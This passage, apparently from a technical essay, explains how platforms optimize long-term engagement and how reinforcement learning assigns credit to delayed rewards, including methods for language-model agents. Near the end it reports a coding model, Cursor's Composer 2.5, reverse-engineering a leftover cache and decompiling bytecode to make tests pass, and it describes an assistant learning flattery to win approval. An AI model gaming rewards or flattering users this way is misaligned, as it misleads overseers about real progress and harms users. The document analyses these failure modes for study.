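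Pinterest's 2026 system builds on this approach but uses different surrogates. Wang and colleagues argue that Google's measures of time spent and repeated consumption don't transfer well to a service where people look at pictures for ideas. They also found that lightly sampling many categories predicted less later activity once they adjusted for the number of Pins shown, whereas saving or exploring Pins in many categories predicted more. A platform that copied Google's reward for variety unchanged might therefore encourage light sampling rather than saving or exploring.

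The Pinterest system rewards a recommendation for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session. It adds predictions of these rewards to its existing weighted mix. In a test of three to four weeks, rewarding downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36 percent and weekly active users by 0.1 percent.

Another new signal was a penalty for Pins that people open and leave within a second. The first live experiment improved average results on the home feed, but longer measurement showed falling retention among less active users, the group Pinterest most wanted to keep. Its researchers found that half a second was a better threshold for this group. A month-long test with separate thresholds for less active and more active users showed positive trends in both groups.

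### How Spotify values one recommendation

Spotify learned a value function instead. Ideally, it would predict a user's total future listening if the app recommended a particular podcast today and its existing systems chose everything else. Maystre and colleagues reduced this to a question about one podcast by assuming that recommendations matter because they start habits. They count the days on which a user plays each show, so her total splits neatly into one sum per show. A recommendation then gets credit only for listening to the show it recommends:

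value = (chance of a listen with the recommendation − chance without it) × (listening days if she listens today − listening days if she doesn't)

Both subtractions keep the model from crediting a recommendation for listening that would have happened anyway. Suppose a user plays the same news podcast almost every morning. She has a 90 percent chance of playing it today if it is recommended and an 88 percent chance if it isn't. She will listen on 51 days, including today, if she plays it today and on 49 days if she doesn't. The recommendation is therefore worth 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 days. Without the subtractions, the model would value it at 0.9 × 51, or about 46 days. Recommending a new show that she has a 5 percent chance of trying, and would then play on 8 days in total, is worth 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 days.

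For shows a user has never played, Spotify drops the subtracted terms because people seldom find a particular new show by themselves. The researchers checked this by selecting a show for some users and then not displaying it. These users were about a tenth as likely to discover the show as users who saw the recommendation. The score for a new show is therefore

chance of a first listen × (1 + predicted number of later listening days within 60 days)

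Spotify predicts later days using data from everyone who discovered the show at least 60 days ago, wherever in the app they found it. This provides far more data than recommendations alone, but it assumes that a user who taps a banner will come back as often as a similar user who searched for the show. This surrogacy assumption could easily be false, since people who search for a show may be keener. Spotify tested it in a live experiment, and the predictions almost perfectly matched the later behavior of listeners who came from the banner.

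In that experiment, each user saw one recommendation on a banner, and the researchers followed them for 60 days. The control system chose the show the user was most likely to try. Among users whom the choice of system could affect, the long-term system led to fewer first listens but 81 percent more minutes spent on the recommended show. The median listener's minutes rose by a similar amount, so a few devoted fans don't explain the result.

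The 81 percent figure covers only the recommended show, however, and users may have listened less to other shows. A second experiment partly addressed this problem by measuring listening across the whole app. For nine weeks, Spotify used the long-term score to rank a whole shelf of new podcasts near the top of the home screen. In week eight, users in the treatment group listened to 1.7 percent more podcast minutes in total. This gain is much smaller than 81 percent, but it is better evidence of lasting value and is large for a change to one shelf. It took weeks to build up, so a short test would have underestimated it.

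Counting only listening to the recommended show greatly reduces the data needed. With 2.56 million recommendations, the researchers still couldn't distinguish the old and new banner systems by users' total podcast listening. The estimate based on total listening had a standard error more than 350 times that of their own method, so it would need over 120,000 times as much data to be equally precise. But their method gets this precision by ignoring a recommendation's effects on everything else a user plays. If a dull recommendation makes a user close the app, the method doesn't count the music she would have heard as a loss.

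### How YouTube values a click

YouTube's value function covers what a user does on the whole platform after a click. YouTube previously ranked videos with a hand-designed formula with tuned weights, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Learned Ranking Function* that Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou used similar formulas. Wu, Zhao and colleagues replaced YouTube's formula with a model of a click's lift, which is a user's expected future satisfaction after she clicks on a video minus her expected future satisfaction if she leaves the page without clicking. Her expected satisfaction if she leaves is not zero, because she may come back later through search or the homepage.

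The subtraction matters most for heavy users. Suppose a user's expected future satisfaction is 100 if she leaves the page. Video A has a 10 percent chance of a click and would raise the total to 101, while video B has a 5 percent chance and would raise it to 104. If the system multiplies each chance by the total, A scores 10.1 and B scores 5.2, because any likely click gets a high score when the user's total is large. Multiplying by the lift over 100 instead gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 0.2, so the system ranks B first.

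Wu and colleagues later replaced the plain chance of a click with

chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving)

This assumes that a user goes down the list and, at each video, clicks, moves on or leaves. A video near the top that makes people leave also keeps them from seeing the videos below it, and the formula penalizes it for that.

The system learns continuously from the past few days of data and occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list. These random promotions let it gather data on videos it would otherwise rank low, and give the researchers a less biased sample for checking the model. But people still choose whether to click on the videos they are shown. Someone with a free evening is more likely both to click and to keep watching, so a model that can't detect the free evening will attribute some of the watching to the click.

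In live tests, the first version improved YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 percent over the tuned formula, with a 95 percent interval from 0.04 to 0.38. Adding the chance that a user leaves brought a further 0.66 percent. The second result is more precise and suggests that modeling how people read a list mattered at least as much as predicting their future behavior.

### Rewarding the system when people come back

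A platform can also skip the surrogate and reward its recommender for the user's next visit. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) tested an early version, FeedRec, on artificial and logged shopping data. Its reward was a weighted sum of clicks, scrolling and the inverse of the time until the next visit.

Kuaishou applied the idea in a live app, as described in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023). Each time a user requests more videos, the learner sets eight weights on predictions of outcomes such as watch time, likes and follows, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. The learner tries to minimize the time until the user opens the app again, which it receives as a signal at the end of each session. Later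 sessions count for less, but there is no discount within a session, so the first videos get as much credit as the last.

Heavy users are a problem here too, because they come back quickly whatever the app shows them. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the time a user actually takes to return by an estimate of how long that user would normally take. A user who returns after three hours instead of her usual two has a ratio of 1.5, while one who returns after 36 hours instead of her usual 48 has a ratio of 0.75, which is the better result despite the longer absence. Cai and colleagues also train separate policies for more and less active users.

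In the live test, the comparison system used the same kind of mix, with weights from a general-purpose search. After about 100 days, Kuaishou's new system had 0.45 percent more app openings and 0.2 percent more daily users. Next-day retention rose by only 0.053 percent, but the company regards 0.01 percent as significant at its scale. Much of the gain appeared between days 80 and 100. The learner was still training during the test, so the delay may reflect slow learning as well as slow changes in people's habits. The policy was also trained to increase watch time and interactions, so the result is not due to the retention reward alone.

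AURO, a 2025 successor, likewise turns the time until the next visit into a reward at the end of a session and passes that reward back to earlier ranking decisions. Passing credit back is a research problem of its own, covered in the next section.

Some attempts to train for retention have had unclear results. On the Japanese job-matching service Wantedly, people with few recent matches were much more likely to stop using the service. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) ranked candidates higher in recruiters' lists if they had received fewer than three recent messages from recruiters. In a four-week test, the odds that a user stopped visiting were 4.3 percent lower, with a p-value of 0.128, which implies a 95 percent interval from about 10 percent lower to 1 percent higher.

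Ute and colleagues had randomized recruiters rather than candidates, and about 14,000 of the roughly 20,000 candidates in each group had been shown to recruiters in the other group. This overlap would hide part of any real effect. But the effect may also be small because the original correlation was misleading. People who have lost interest in changing jobs may get few matches and leave, and another message from a recruiter won't necessarily keep them.

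### Training on the effect of a score

*DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's shopping search, is the most direct recent attempt to deal with this problem. It points out that a score can predict how much people spend without helping to make them spend more. For example, a score that favors expensive items may be high mainly for rich customers, who would spend a lot anyway.

Their system trains two neural networks together. One combines 17 existing predictions, such as the chance of a click or of a purchase above a certain price, into a score for each item. The other predicts a customer's spending over four days from her characteristics and the average score of the items she saw. The researchers raise the average score fed to the second network by 5 percent and measure how much its predicted spending rises. They train the first network to maximize this increase.

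By this measure, a 5 percent increase in the final score raises predicted spending by 5.3 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for a score trained only to correlate with high spending. The comparison favors the new method because the test uses the same kind of estimate that the method trains on. The causal term alone reached 3.1 percent, while a simpler term, which only ranks customers by score and by spending after adjusting both for what is normal for that kind of customer, reached 4.8 percent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from adjusting for the kind of customer rather than from the causal term.

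Neither term uses random variation in what people see, so the estimate is causal only if the recorded characteristics capture everything important that affects both a customer's scores and her spending. Someone who has just moved house will search for expensive furniture and buy it, and that purchase may be counted as an effect of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomly varying the score's weight in the ranking to get experimental data on its effect.

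In a 41-day A/B test, the new score raised spending by 0.36 percent over a conventional estimate of each item's expected sales. This is good evidence that the whole system works better than the old one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the causal training, because no group in the test had the purely predictive score. "Long-term" also means only four days here. The method compares customers at a fixed number of items seen, so it leaves out any gain from making people come back and search more, which is much of what other platforms mean by long-term value.

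### Coming back and being better off

Nearly all these tests measured how much people used or spent on a platform. YouTube's metric is meant to capture satisfaction, but it is still the company's own measure. The Kuaishou system gets the same reward whether a user opens the app because she enjoyed yesterday's videos or because she can't stop herself. Retention is therefore a surrogate for the user's benefit, and as with any surrogate, a system can learn to raise it without benefiting the user.

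The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends external surveys of whether people regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it. A recommender that raised both retention and regret could appear to succeed in a live test while failing to meet users' own long-term preferences. Some recent systems train on surveys, but surveys that ask whether people intend to return have much the same limitation, because people can expect to return to something they wish they could quit.

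Averages that cover only the people who remain can mislead, even as measures of business value. Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, warn that a change can look good at first and neutral later while the platform loses value because users leave. If 1,000 people listen for 30 minutes a day and a change drives 50 away, the other 950 may still average 30 minutes, but total listening has fallen by 5 percent. Spotify's value model couldn't measure such a loss because it assumes recommendations have no effect on whether people leave.

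## Assigning credit to the actions behind a late outcome

Kuaishou's recommender learns from how soon users come back, and it gives the first video of a session as much credit for the next visit as the last one. This is a reasonable default when nobody knows which video mattered, but it makes learning slow. Reinforcement learning researchers have spent decades looking for better methods, and one artificial example is enough to compare most of them.

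An agent chooses A or B at step 1. At step 100, it gets a reward of 10 if it chose A and nothing if it chose B. At each of the 98 steps in between, it gets a random reward with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whatever it chose. The return is the undiscounted sum of all the rewards. Pignatelli and colleagues introduce the idea of credit with a smaller problem of the same kind, in which the first action alone decides the outcome.

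### How slowly a late reward travels back

The obvious method is to try each choice many times and average the returns. The 98 random rewards give each return a variance of 98, so after n episodes of each choice, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(98/n + 98/n) = √(196/n)

It takes 196 episodes of each choice to bring the standard error down to 1. The learner can detect a difference of 10 with fewer, since 8 episodes of each choice give a standard error of about 5. To be equally sure, it would need 100 times as many episodes if the reward at step 100 were 1 instead of 10, and ten times as many if there were ten times as many random rewards in between.

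Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end of the episode. After every step, the learner moves its value for the state it has just left toward the reward it got plus its value for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the old state, s′ is the next state, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor (1 in the example) and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the TD error, which averages zero once the values are correct.

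Suppose the learner starts with a table of zeros, updates it after each step and always chooses A. The random rewards average out, so we can ignore them for now. In the first episode, the reward of 10 raises only the value at step 100. In the second, the value at step 99 also rises, because the value at step 100 is no longer zero. The reward's effect moves back one step per episode and reaches step 1 in the hundredth. Even then, only a tiny part of the reward reaches step 1 unless α is 1. With α at 0.1, the value of choosing A at step 1 takes about 1,000 episodes to reach 5, half its correct value.

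A learner that stores the episode and updates from the last step backward, with α set to 1, carries the reward to step 1 in a single pass. It also carries back the 98 random rewards, so the result is exactly the whole return that the first method averages.

Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two methods. The learner keeps a trace for each state it has visited, and each new TD error updates all of those states in proportion to their traces. A trace shrinks by a factor of γλ per step, where λ is the trace decay, so after k steps its weight is

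(γλ)ᵏ

With λ at 0.9, the weight over the 99 steps from the choice to the reward is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003. The reward of 10 therefore raises the value of A by only 0.0003 × α in the first episode, while the action at step 99, which had no influence on the reward, gets a weight of 0.9. Raising λ to 0.99 increases the weight on step 1 to 0.37, and setting it to 1 restores the full return, with all its noise. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) calls distributing credit by recency naive, and it is in this example, because the oldest action is the only one that affects the reward.

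### Paying the reward in advance

A designer who already suspects that A is good can add a reward for choosing it, but the extra reward can change what the agent ends up doing. If the washing-machine company gives its assistant a point whenever a buyer says she now understands something, the assistant may learn to confuse her first so that it can clear things up.

Potential-based shaping removes this danger. The designer assigns every state a potential Φ, which is a guess at how promising the state is, and adds to each reward

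F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The assistant now gains a point when the buyer comes to understand something and loses it when she becomes confused. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the idea as subtracting each potential again in the very next transition. Over an episode of T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + … = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

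If the last state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(first state), which no action can affect. The returns of all policies shift by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that this is true even if the potential is wrong, as long as it is zero in every state where an episode can end.

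In the example, the designer could give every state that follows A a potential of 10. The agent then gets 10 points immediately after choosing A and loses them at step 100, when the real reward arrives. A one-step TD learner starts raising the value of A in the first episode. A learner that averages whole returns doesn't benefit, because the added and subtracted points cancel within each return.

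If the designer mistakenly gives the potential to the states after B, the agent gets 10 points for choosing B and loses them at step 100. The returns are still 10 for A and 0 for B, but the TD learner will prefer B until the loss has propagated back to the initial choice, which takes at least 100 episodes. So the guarantee applies to what the agent eventually learns, and a bad potential can make learning take much longer. If the designer also forgets to set the final potential to zero, the agent never loses the 10 points, and B always looks as good as A.

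Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the result in 1999. They also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates with its qualifications. Apart from rescaling the original reward, no other form of extra reward that depends only on a step's state, action and next state is sure to preserve the best policy in every environment. The same paper points out that an agent going around in a circle can collect positive shaping rewards on some steps but can't raise its return by looping. This corrects the common misstatement that the agent collects no shaping reward.

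Shaping may offer a safer way to train on a surrogate. If the company adds a point for a thumbs-up to the reward for the buyer's six-week verdict, the assistant has a permanent reason to seek approval. The company can instead treat the thumbs-up as a potential, adding the point right away and subtracting it when the verdict comes in. The assistant then learns sooner and has no lasting reason to prefer approval to good advice. This works only if the verdict comes in, because otherwise the assistant just gains a point and loses it again.

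The best potential Φ would be the highest return achievable from each state. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(s), so with this potential the best action would always have a shaped value of zero and any mistake would have a negative one. The learner would only need to look one step ahead. Designers don't have this potential, because anyone who knew it would already have solved the problem.

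### Moving the return to the step that earned it

*RUDDER* (2018) gets something like this potential from data. As *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes it, a neural network with memory processes an episode and predicts its return. RUDDER then splits the prediction among the steps, crediting each step with the change in the prediction there.

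If the agent chooses A and B equally often, the network should predict a return of 5 before the choice. The prediction rises to 10 after A and falls to 0 after B, so step 1 gets +5 or −5. Each random reward changes the prediction by its own size, so it stays at the step where it occurred. Step 100 gets nothing, because the prediction has accounted for the 10 points since step 1. The changes add up to the last prediction minus the first. If the last prediction equals the real return, RUDDER shifts every episode's total by the same constant, and the best policy is unchanged for the same reason as in shaping.

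On an artificial task, RUDDER's learning time was about the same with a reward delay of 10 steps (3,520) as with 50 (3,884). For a learner that averaged whole returns, it rose from 10,921 to 73,243. Q-learning, a one-step TD method, needed 66,141 even at a delay of 10. Individual runs varied a lot, but the gap at long delays is far too large to be due to chance. The task suits RUDDER because its network can easily recognize the event that matters. The network still has to learn which event that is from complete episodes, so RUDDER replaces a hard reinforcement learning problem with a prediction problem that may or may not be easier.

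Some methods redistribute a return more crudely. One uses least squares to fit a reward for every step, so that the rewards add up to the return. Another divides the return equally among the steps, which in the example gives each of the 99 irrelevant actions as much credit as the choice of A.

A prediction can also change for reasons unrelated to the action. Suppose the shopping assistant asks a routine question and the buyer replies that she has just moved to a house with a huge laundry room. Her predicted satisfaction jumps, and the question gets the credit. This luck averages out over thousands of conversations, because other buyers answer the same question differently, but we can't distinguish it from the effect of good advice in a single conversation.

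### Working backward from the outcome

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) starts from what happened later and asks how likely it is that the agent had taken a particular action. The learner compares this with how likely the action was beforehand:

ratio = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

Here π is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and h is the probability that it took a, given that the outcome occurred. (Human evaluators can also rate in hindsight, but they judge the consequences of an action, whereas h is only a probability about which action it was.)

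Suppose again that the agent chooses A half the time. In episodes that end with 10 points, it always chose A, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for A and 0 for B. The agent takes a given action at step 50 equally often whether or not the episode ends with 10 points, so that action's ratio is 1. The agent credits each action with the reward times (ratio − 1), which is +10 for A, −10 for B and 0 for the action at step 50. It can calculate the credit for B even in an episode where it chose A, so it can learn about both choices from a single episode.

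The random rewards should also drop out. A high reward at step 50 is no evidence about the choice at step 1, so the ratio is 1 and the credit is zero. But this works only if the learner conditions on the reward. The original definition conditions on a later state, and the state at step 50 has to include a record of the choice, since the choice still determines what happens at step 100. Given that state, the probability of A is 1, so the ratio returns to 2 and the random rewards add noise again.

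The learner also doesn't know h. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) describes the usual remedy of training a second model to predict the action from the state and what came later. When an action is rare, small errors in this model can greatly distort the credit that action receives. For example, if the agent takes an irrelevant action 1 percent of the time and the model estimates h at 3 percent instead of the correct 1 percent, the action appears to have tripled the chance of success.

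### One score for a whole attempt

Developers now face the same problem with language-model agents, which search the web, write code or operate software over many turns. A common way to train them is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets the score

(reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's score. In a successful attempt to put a mug in the microwave, walking into the wrong room and finding the mug both get +1.73.

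This isn't biased, because walking into the wrong room happens in failed attempts too, and its credit eventually averages out. But the number of attempts needed grows with the length of the task, just as it did with the random rewards. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and finds that in both training and evaluation, a single score at the end carries less information as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by constructing scores for individual steps.

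Four methods from 2026 assign credit to actions in different ways. Three of them use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store in which the agent must buy a product that fits a description.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method in which the agent grades its own actions. HCAPO shows the model the successful outcome and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. This takes only about 8 percent of the training time because it only requires scoring existing text. Ideally, each hindsight probability would be divided by the action's probability before the outcome was known. That earlier probability is hard to calculate, so HCAPO divides by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the attempt, which can give credit to the wrong actions.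 Suppose an attempt has two actions, a routine one whose probability is 0.95 both before and after the model is shown the outcome, and a crucial one whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The true ratios are 1 and 3, but HCAPO divides both hindsight probabilities by their average of 0.775, so the routine action gets 1.2 and the crucial one only 0.8. HCAPO clearly improves on GRPO, but part of the gain may come from favoring actions to which the model already assigns high probability.

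Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, calculate the ratio without estimating h at all. By Bayes' rule,

h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

If an action always leads to the same next state, the numerator is the chance of success from that state. Suppose the agent succeeds in 20 percent of attempts from the hallway and in 60 percent once it has opened the right cupboard. Opening the cupboard then has a ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3. Zhu and colleagues use the logarithm, about 1.1, so that going back to the hallway subtracts exactly as much credit as leaving it added. To estimate the chances of success, they merge identical states from eight attempts into one graph and work backward from the end points. A failed attempt can then still help if it passes through a state from which another attempt succeeded.

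If an agent gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, its value function is its chance of success. Hindsight credit in this setting is therefore a ratio of two values, while a TD error is the difference between them (here 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4).

The assumption that actions have predictable results is reasonable in a simulated kitchen but not in a conversation, where the buyer with the laundry room would again cause a routine question to get too much credit. GraphHCA also gives no step credit at a state that occurs only once in the group. Two conversations rarely pass through the same state, so for the shopping assistant the method would mostly reduce to GRPO.

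*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines two scores that others had already developed. One is the score for the whole attempt, and the other compares actions taken from the same state. The method, GACA, gives the second score a weight of

0.5 + 0.25 × (surprise of this response / average surprise in the attempt)

up to a maximum of 1. Surprise is how improbable the model found its own response. An average response gets 75 percent of its credit from the step score, and one that is twice as surprising gets all of it. The reasoning is that a model is unsure where it has real alternatives, and those are the places where comparing actions is informative. In a check on 64 states, the agent did vary its actions more in the more surprising ones.

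*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, deals with longer research tasks. The agent has to summarize its work whenever its memory fills up, and it cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. In a successful attempt, cited turns get extra credit. An agent that grades itself can cheat, for example by citing every turn, so Yin and colleagues compare citations across attempts. A turn gets even more credit if several successful attempts cite it and no failed attempt does. It gets no bonus if both successful and failed attempts cite it, and a larger penalty if only failed attempts keep citing it.

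| Method | Benchmark and model size | GRPO or equivalent | New method | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld, 7 billion parameters | 77.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| HCAPO | WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 73.4% | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| GraphHCA | WebShop, 7 billion | 75.4% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GACA | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 85.9% | 96.9% | 93.1% |
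| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus, 8 billion | 27.7% | 40.6% | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus, 32 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 41.4% |

(BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions that require many searches through a fixed set of documents.)

In every row, crediting steps separately beats giving the whole attempt one score, often by a lot. The step-level methods differ much less from each other, and I wouldn't rank them by those differences. With models of the same size, GRPO scores 66.1 percent on WebShop in one paper and 75.4 percent in another, a larger gap than HCAPO's whole gain on WebShop.

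GACA's measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. Its success rate of 96.9 percent is 24 points above a published GRPO result of 72.8 percent. But a version that its developers trained in their own set-up with only the attempt-level score reached 85.9 percent, so more than half of the 24 points comes from something other than better credit assignment. The best fixed mixture of the two scores is a fairer baseline, and it reached 93.1 percent. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each attempt lowered success to 88.5 percent, which is good evidence that it matters which steps get the credit. However, each setting had only one training run, and the developers picked the best checkpoint by its validation score.

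The Self-Credit results suggest that an agent's own judgment of which steps mattered can be unreliable. When Yin and colleagues removed the comparison across attempts and relied only on the agent's citations, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.9 percent, compared with 32.1 percent for a method that also writes summaries but credits every turn equally. The larger model scored higher with its own citations (41.0 against 36.9 percent), so bigger models may assess their own work more accurately. The test has only 83 questions, each worth 1.2 points, so a few lucky answers could account for some of these differences.

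### A hint at the faulty turn

Some mistakes barely affect the final reward, so no method of dividing that reward among the actions will reveal them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding agent that calls a tool which doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on. The mistake hardly changes the final reward because the attempt includes hundreds of other calls.

Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The hint makes the model less likely to call the missing tool and more likely to call a real one. Cursor then trains the model, on that turn only, to match without the hint the probabilities it had with it. Training also still uses the usual reward for the whole attempt.

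Unlike the hindsight methods, a written hint adds information that the final reward doesn't contain, because its writer already knows what the agent should have done. Hints are therefore useful for faults a reader can see immediately, such as poor coding style or a confusing explanation. They would help less with washing machines, since nobody can write the right hint until they know what went wrong. Cursor used the method for a range of behaviors but published no comparison that isolates its effect.

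### A value function is a surrogate index

The methods so far use predictions of the return to train an agent. A surrogate index is the same kind of prediction, made for an experiment. If the state after one week consists of a buyer's surrogates and earlier characteristics, and the six-week verdict is the only reward, then without discounting

V(state after one week) = E[Y | S, X] = surrogate index

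where Y is the verdict, S the surrogates and X the earlier characteristics. Both are the average verdict among buyers with the same record after one week.

The gain in precision has the same source. In the 100-step example, an analyst who knows the values of the states after A and B can compare 10 with 0 immediately, without observing the random rewards. The surrogate index for the GAIN job-training program was more precise than the nine-year experiment for the same reason.

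The value function also needs an assumption like surrogacy. The Markov condition is that

P(next state | current state and action, everything earlier) = P(next state | current state and action)

so the past matters only through what the current state records. If the treatment is over and the state satisfies this condition, the treatment can affect the future only through the state. That is the surrogacy assumption, with the state as the surrogates. The two also fail together. If the assistant talks a buyer out of measuring her doorway, and the company records her good mood but not the missing measurement, then her state leaves out something that affects her verdict, and both the value function and the index will be too optimistic.

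To fit a surrogate index, a company needs people it has followed all the way to the outcome. TD learning relies on the condition at every step, so it can combine one week of data from new buyers with one week from buyers in their second week, and so on, without following anybody for six weeks. However, an error in the estimate at any step carries over to the estimates for all earlier steps.

### Treatments that continue after the experiment

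This chaining helps with a case that a surrogate index handles badly. A company usually tests a feature for a few weeks and then keeps it for years. Surrogacy requires treated and untreated users with the same surrogates on day 14 to have the same expected long-term outcome, but the treated users keep using the feature after day 14. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that a surrogate index then estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the company measures the surrogates.

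The difference can be enormous. Suppose subscribers keep 90 percent of any extra viewing from one month to the next, and a new feature adds one more hour every month it is switched on. After a month, treated subscribers watch one hour more. An index fitted to old data predicts that this hour will fade, leaving 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.3 extra hours in month 12. But if the feature stays on, the effect in month 12 is

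1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹¹ ≈ 7.2 hours

The index isn't wrong about what happens to the first hour. It just leaves out the eleven that follow.

Tran and colleagues, all three of them researchers at Netflix, instead learn a separate value function for each arm of the experiment. van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference*, a follow-up with the same three researchers among its contributors, write it as

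q(s, d) = E[Y + γ × q(S′, d) | S = s, D = d]

where D is the arm (1 for treatment, 0 for control), Y is now the outcome in one period, such as a month's revenue, and S′ is the state at the start of the next period. The value of being in state s with the feature is this month's outcome plus the discounted value of next month's state, still with the feature. The long-term effect is the average of q(S₀, 1) − q(S₀, 0) over users' starting states S₀. Tran and colleagues multiply it by (1 − γ), which turns a discounted total into an average per period.

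The method doesn't need historical data linking surrogates to outcomes. It assumes that the state satisfies the Markov condition and that the difference between the arms keeps evolving by the same rules as during the experiment. Novelty can break the second assumption. Most of the early gain from Pinterest's notification badges later disappeared, and a method that learned its rules in the first week would have predicted that the gain would last. Recording how long each user has had the feature doesn't fix this, because nobody in a short experiment has had it for long.

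In a simulated streaming service, Tran and colleagues used only two periods of data to estimate the effects of treatments lasting from one to 120 periods. Their estimates closely followed the true effects, while the surrogate index gave the same estimate for every duration. When they added a hidden state that influenced what subscribers did next, their method became severely biased and underestimated the effect. In a simulator of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the index did as well as their method for ventilation alone, because the effect of ventilation didn't depend on how long it lasted. The effect of ventilation with antibiotics did grow with duration, and the index failed to capture this.

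All of this evidence comes from simulations, where the researchers could choose whether the assumptions held. Van der Laan and colleagues emphasize a further problem in real experiments. Random assignment ensures that similar users get both versions today, but it doesn't ensure that the experiment includes users like those the feature will eventually create. If the feature turns light viewers into people who watch 40 hours a month, and hardly anyone in the experiment watches that much, the estimate depends on very few people. A type of user who is ten times as common in the long run as in the experiment gets a weight of 10, which the variance formula squares to 100.

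Their remedy is to restrict the value function. For instance, an analyst can estimate it flexibly for the existing product, which has plenty of data, and use only a few parameters to describe how it differs for the new version. This makes the estimate more stable. If the restriction is wrong, the estimate is still a well-defined approximation, but it may be far from the true effect.

### Accurate credit for the wrong reward

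Every method that divides up a reward takes the reward as given. Suppose a flattering message from the shopping assistant raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 0.2 to 0.6 but does not improve the buyer's verdict six weeks later. If the company trains on the thumbs-up, the hindsight ratio for the flattery is 3, the same as for opening the right cupboard, and the calculation is correct. GRPO would give all twenty messages the same score and need many conversations to single out the flattery, so an assistant trained with better credit assignment would learn approval gaming faster.

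The guarantee for shaping has the same limitation. Shaping preserves the best policy for whatever the reward measures, so if the reward is a thumbs-up and flattery is the best way to get one, the best policy is still to flatter.

Something similar happened while Cursor was training Composer 2.5. In some tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the program's tests passed. In one case, the model found a leftover cache and reverse-engineered it to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a piece of third-party software. A perfect credit-assignment method would have traced the passed tests to those steps and reinforced them. Cursor discovered the workarounds with separate monitoring tools.

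Scores for individual steps can make a bad reward harder to notice. *The Horizon Gap* warns that researchers may train and evaluate agents with step-level measures that share assumptions about what counts as progress. If both measures treat reassuring a buyer as progress, the assistant's scores will improve on both even as more buyers get machines that don't fit through their doorways. Only information about how the purchases turned out can correct this, and dividing a buyer's thumbs-up among the steps doesn't add that information.

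## Collecting feedback after the consequences are known

The company can find out how a purchase turned out by asking the buyer again once she has used the machine. Her second answer is a hindsight rating, a judgment made after seeing the consequences. An immediate rating is made before the consequences are known, so an immediate rating of advice is a forecast of how the advice will work out, and the buyer bases much of that forecast on information from the adviser. University teaching has the same problem, because students usually rate a professor before they find out whether the course prepared them for the next one.

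### Students who rated their professors too early

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigned students to professors in its core courses, so good students couldn't choose good professors. Everyone taking introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exam, and the professors marked the exams together, each grading one question for all the students. All students then had to take later courses in mathematics, physics and engineering that built on calculus, whether or not they liked it.

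Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's effect on students' results in calculus and in the later courses. A professor one standard deviation better than average on either measure raised the corresponding results by about 0.05 standard deviations. But professors who did well on one measure tended not to do well on the other.

| Two measures of the same professors | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
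| Student evaluations and calculus results | 0.36 |
| Student evaluations and later results | −0.31 |
| Calculus results and later results | −0.68 |

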